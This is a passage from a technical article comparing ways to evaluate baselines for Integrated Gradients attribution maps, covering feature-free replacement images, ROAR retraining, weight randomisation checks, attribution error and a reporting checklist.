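*Back to the Baseline* objects that a good reconstruction can restore the evidence that the test removed. Its example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the test removes the snow, but the generator fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter scene. The classifier's output barely changes, so the correct map gets a bad score. In another example, one map highlighted random pixels and another a structured region, but the generator restored the same content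 in both cases, so both maps got the same deletion score.

The disagreement resembles the dispute over Shapley values between the interventional and conditional approaches. Filling a gap with black tests how the network responds when the snow's pixels change, even if the result is unrealistic. Filling it with a plausible reconstruction tests whether those pixels contain information the network can't get from the rest of the picture. A user who wants to know whether the network relies on snow needs the first test, but a generator performs the second.

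### A replacement image with no features

Since a generator that sees the picture may restore the evidence, *Back to the Baseline* proposes a replacement that depends on the network but not on the picture. It searches for an image that produces no activity in the last layer of features before the logits. If $h(x)$ is the list of those features, the image is

$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m\, e^{i\varphi^*}\big), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \big\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m\, e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2 .$$

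Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image from wave patterns with strengths $m$ and positions $\varphi$. The search adjusts only the positions. The strengths stay fixed at the dataset's averages, which gives the image a natural mixture of coarse and fine detail. The technique comes from feature visualisation, which is normally used to find images that activate part of a network as strongly as possible.

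If the search succeeds, the logits equal the last layer's biases, so the image contributes nothing to them. The predicted probabilities are nearly equal only if those biases are similar. Tan's maximum entropy baseline also comes from the network alone, but its goal is equal probabilities instead of absent features.

The paper reports that such images, generated for nine ImageNet models, differed greatly between models. It also reports that the new replacement removes information more efficiently than the standard schemes while staying closer to the training data. However, a good removal score follows almost by design, because the score measures the size of the logits and the search drives the input to the last layer towards zero. Closeness to the training data is more informative, although it also depends on the features that the search manipulates.

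The search cannot guarantee the best solution, because it can get stuck at a point where no small change improves the image. Even a perfect solution removes the features only when the replacement image is used whole. A deletion test mixes patches of it with patches of the photograph, and the borders between them can create new features. Using a different replacement for each network also makes scores harder to compare between networks. A better trade-off between removal and realism does not prove that the resulting ranking of maps is correct.

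### Retraining the network

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a network on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels in all training and test images and trains a new network on the altered training images. If accuracy falls much further than it does when random pixels are replaced, the highest-ranked pixels matter for the task. A companion test keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether a network can still learn from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) still names the shift away from the training data as a major concern with tests that skip retraining.

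Retraining takes a lot of computation. Comparing five baselines at five levels of removal requires training 25 new networks, not counting the random controls. Retraining also tests the dataset more than the original network. The Distill article gives the example of two highly correlated features, of which the network uses only one. An accurate map highlights that feature, but when it is removed, a new network learns to use the other, and its accuracy hardly changes.

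On the altered MNIST digits, EG correctly identifies the corner patch as the network's main source of evidence, but a test that retrains the network would make EG's map appear to have found almost nothing. Blacking out the corner in every image leaves ordinary MNIST, which a small network can learn to classify with about 98% accuracy.

Even with retraining, the test result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a map of an ordinary MNIST digit ranks the white strokes first. If the test replaces them with black, the digit vanishes and the map would look excellent. If it replaces them with grey, a retrained network can easily read the grey digit left on the black background, so the same map would look useless.

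### Randomising the network

A quicker check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. A related check is to train a network on shuffled labels. According to Sarpong and Commey, IG passed both checks in published experiments, while guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, failed both. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

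Randomising a network's weights changes the gradients but not the pixel differences $x_i - x'_i$, so it can show what the baseline itself contributes to a map. With a black baseline, IG gives the background of an MNIST digit zero attribution whether or not the network is trained, so the digit's shape is visible in both maps. With a blurred baseline, the outlines in a photograph can remain visible for the same reason. Whatever remains after randomisation may come from the baseline and should not count as evidence about the network.

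An attribution map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one isn't always wrong. The Distill article describes a second altered version of MNIST, with noise scattered over each image and the intensity of the noise encoding the digit. One network learned to classify these images with over 99% accuracy, while another had random weights and did no better than guessing. Their EG maps looked the same because the images were designed to produce that result. The article adds that networks with different architectures can have very different maps even when all perform well, so nobody knows how much a trained network's map should differ from a random one's.

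### Can attribution error compare baselines?

Cui and Fan reject most of these tests. In their view, comparing maps with human judgement assumes that people and the network recognise objects in the same way. They also object to removing pixels one after another, because this measures a pixel's effect only in the presence of the others. They compare it to giving a father all the credit for a child because there would be no child without him, though the mother was just as necessary.

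They propose judging a map instead by its completeness error, which they call attribution error. This measure does separate IG from methods that use a single gradient. They attributed a VGG network's logits on 5,000 ImageNet photographs to its features at five successive stages, with an all-zero image as the baseline. IG with 256 steps had errors between 0.08 and 0.18, whereas LayerCAM, which uses gradients only at the input, had errors between 17 and 288.

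Attribution error cannot be used to choose between baselines, because exact IG satisfies completeness for every baseline and any remaining error comes from numerical integration. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* studies polynomial networks, where eight evaluation points were enough to reduce the error to machine precision.

Ranking baselines by their error at a fixed number of steps would favor baselines that explain nothing. For the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the baseline 1.5 has an error of 0 with a single step, but its attribution is also 0. The baseline 0 gives the input full credit but has an error of 0.04 after 25 steps. Using the input as its own baseline always gives an error of 0, but it leaves the attribution map blank.

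The error also doesn't depend on how a map divides the total among pixels. Giving every pixel an equal share of $F(x) - F(x')$ satisfies the criterion perfectly without using the gradients. Similarly, Cui and Fan found that maps from different stages of the network looked very different but all had small errors. They conclude that all of these maps are valid explanations of the output.

They let the user choose any image as the baseline, depending on the comparison of interest. They do not claim that the error can rank baselines, and they say that comparing the errors of methods with different baselines is not strictly appropriate.

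### What a study should report

No test settles the choice of baseline, so readers need to know which choices produced a map and its score. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Studies that follow it state the assumptions that define their method, which the survey groups under five headings: how the method represents absent features, the reference, the path, the distribution of any perturbations, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network. They argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if a study doesn't state its baseline or presents its map as the only correct one.

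Two of the ten items concern evaluation. Tests often disagree, and the survey cites earlier work in which the method that ranked highest on one test often ranked lowest on another. It therefore recommends using several kinds of test and reporting where they conflict. A study comparing two methods should also use the same baseline and other assumptions for both, because otherwise the difference in results may come from those assumptions rather than the methods.

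For a study of IG baselines, the evidence above suggests reporting at least the following details.

| Detail to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The output explained, as a logit or a probability | It changes which part of the path dominates the map |
| The baseline as an ordinary picture, with the network's prediction for it | An image that looks empty may get a confident prediction |
| The number of steps and the attribution error | They show whether the integral has converged |
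| How the test orders pixels, by signed or absolute attributions | The two orders answer different questions |
| The replacement values in every ablation test | They can decide which baseline wins |
| Scores for a random map and for the pixel difference alone | They show how much the gradients add |

Murphy and Shrestha describe their random baselines in the detail that such baselines need. In their image experiments, EG used 50 samples from a pool of 100 randomly selected ImageNet training images, which shows that the pool lacked at least 900 of the 1,000 classes. For tabular data, they used 64 training points and GradientShap with its noise set to zero. The noise setting needs to be reported because versions of this method with and without noise share a name.

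Studies that use ablation tests could also score every baseline with every replacement, as in the table for the three-pixel model, and publish all the scores. If a baseline scores best only when the test uses the same kind of image, the match may explain the result. The case for a baseline is stronger when it also scores best with other replacements, especially if its attributions identify planted shortcuts as well.
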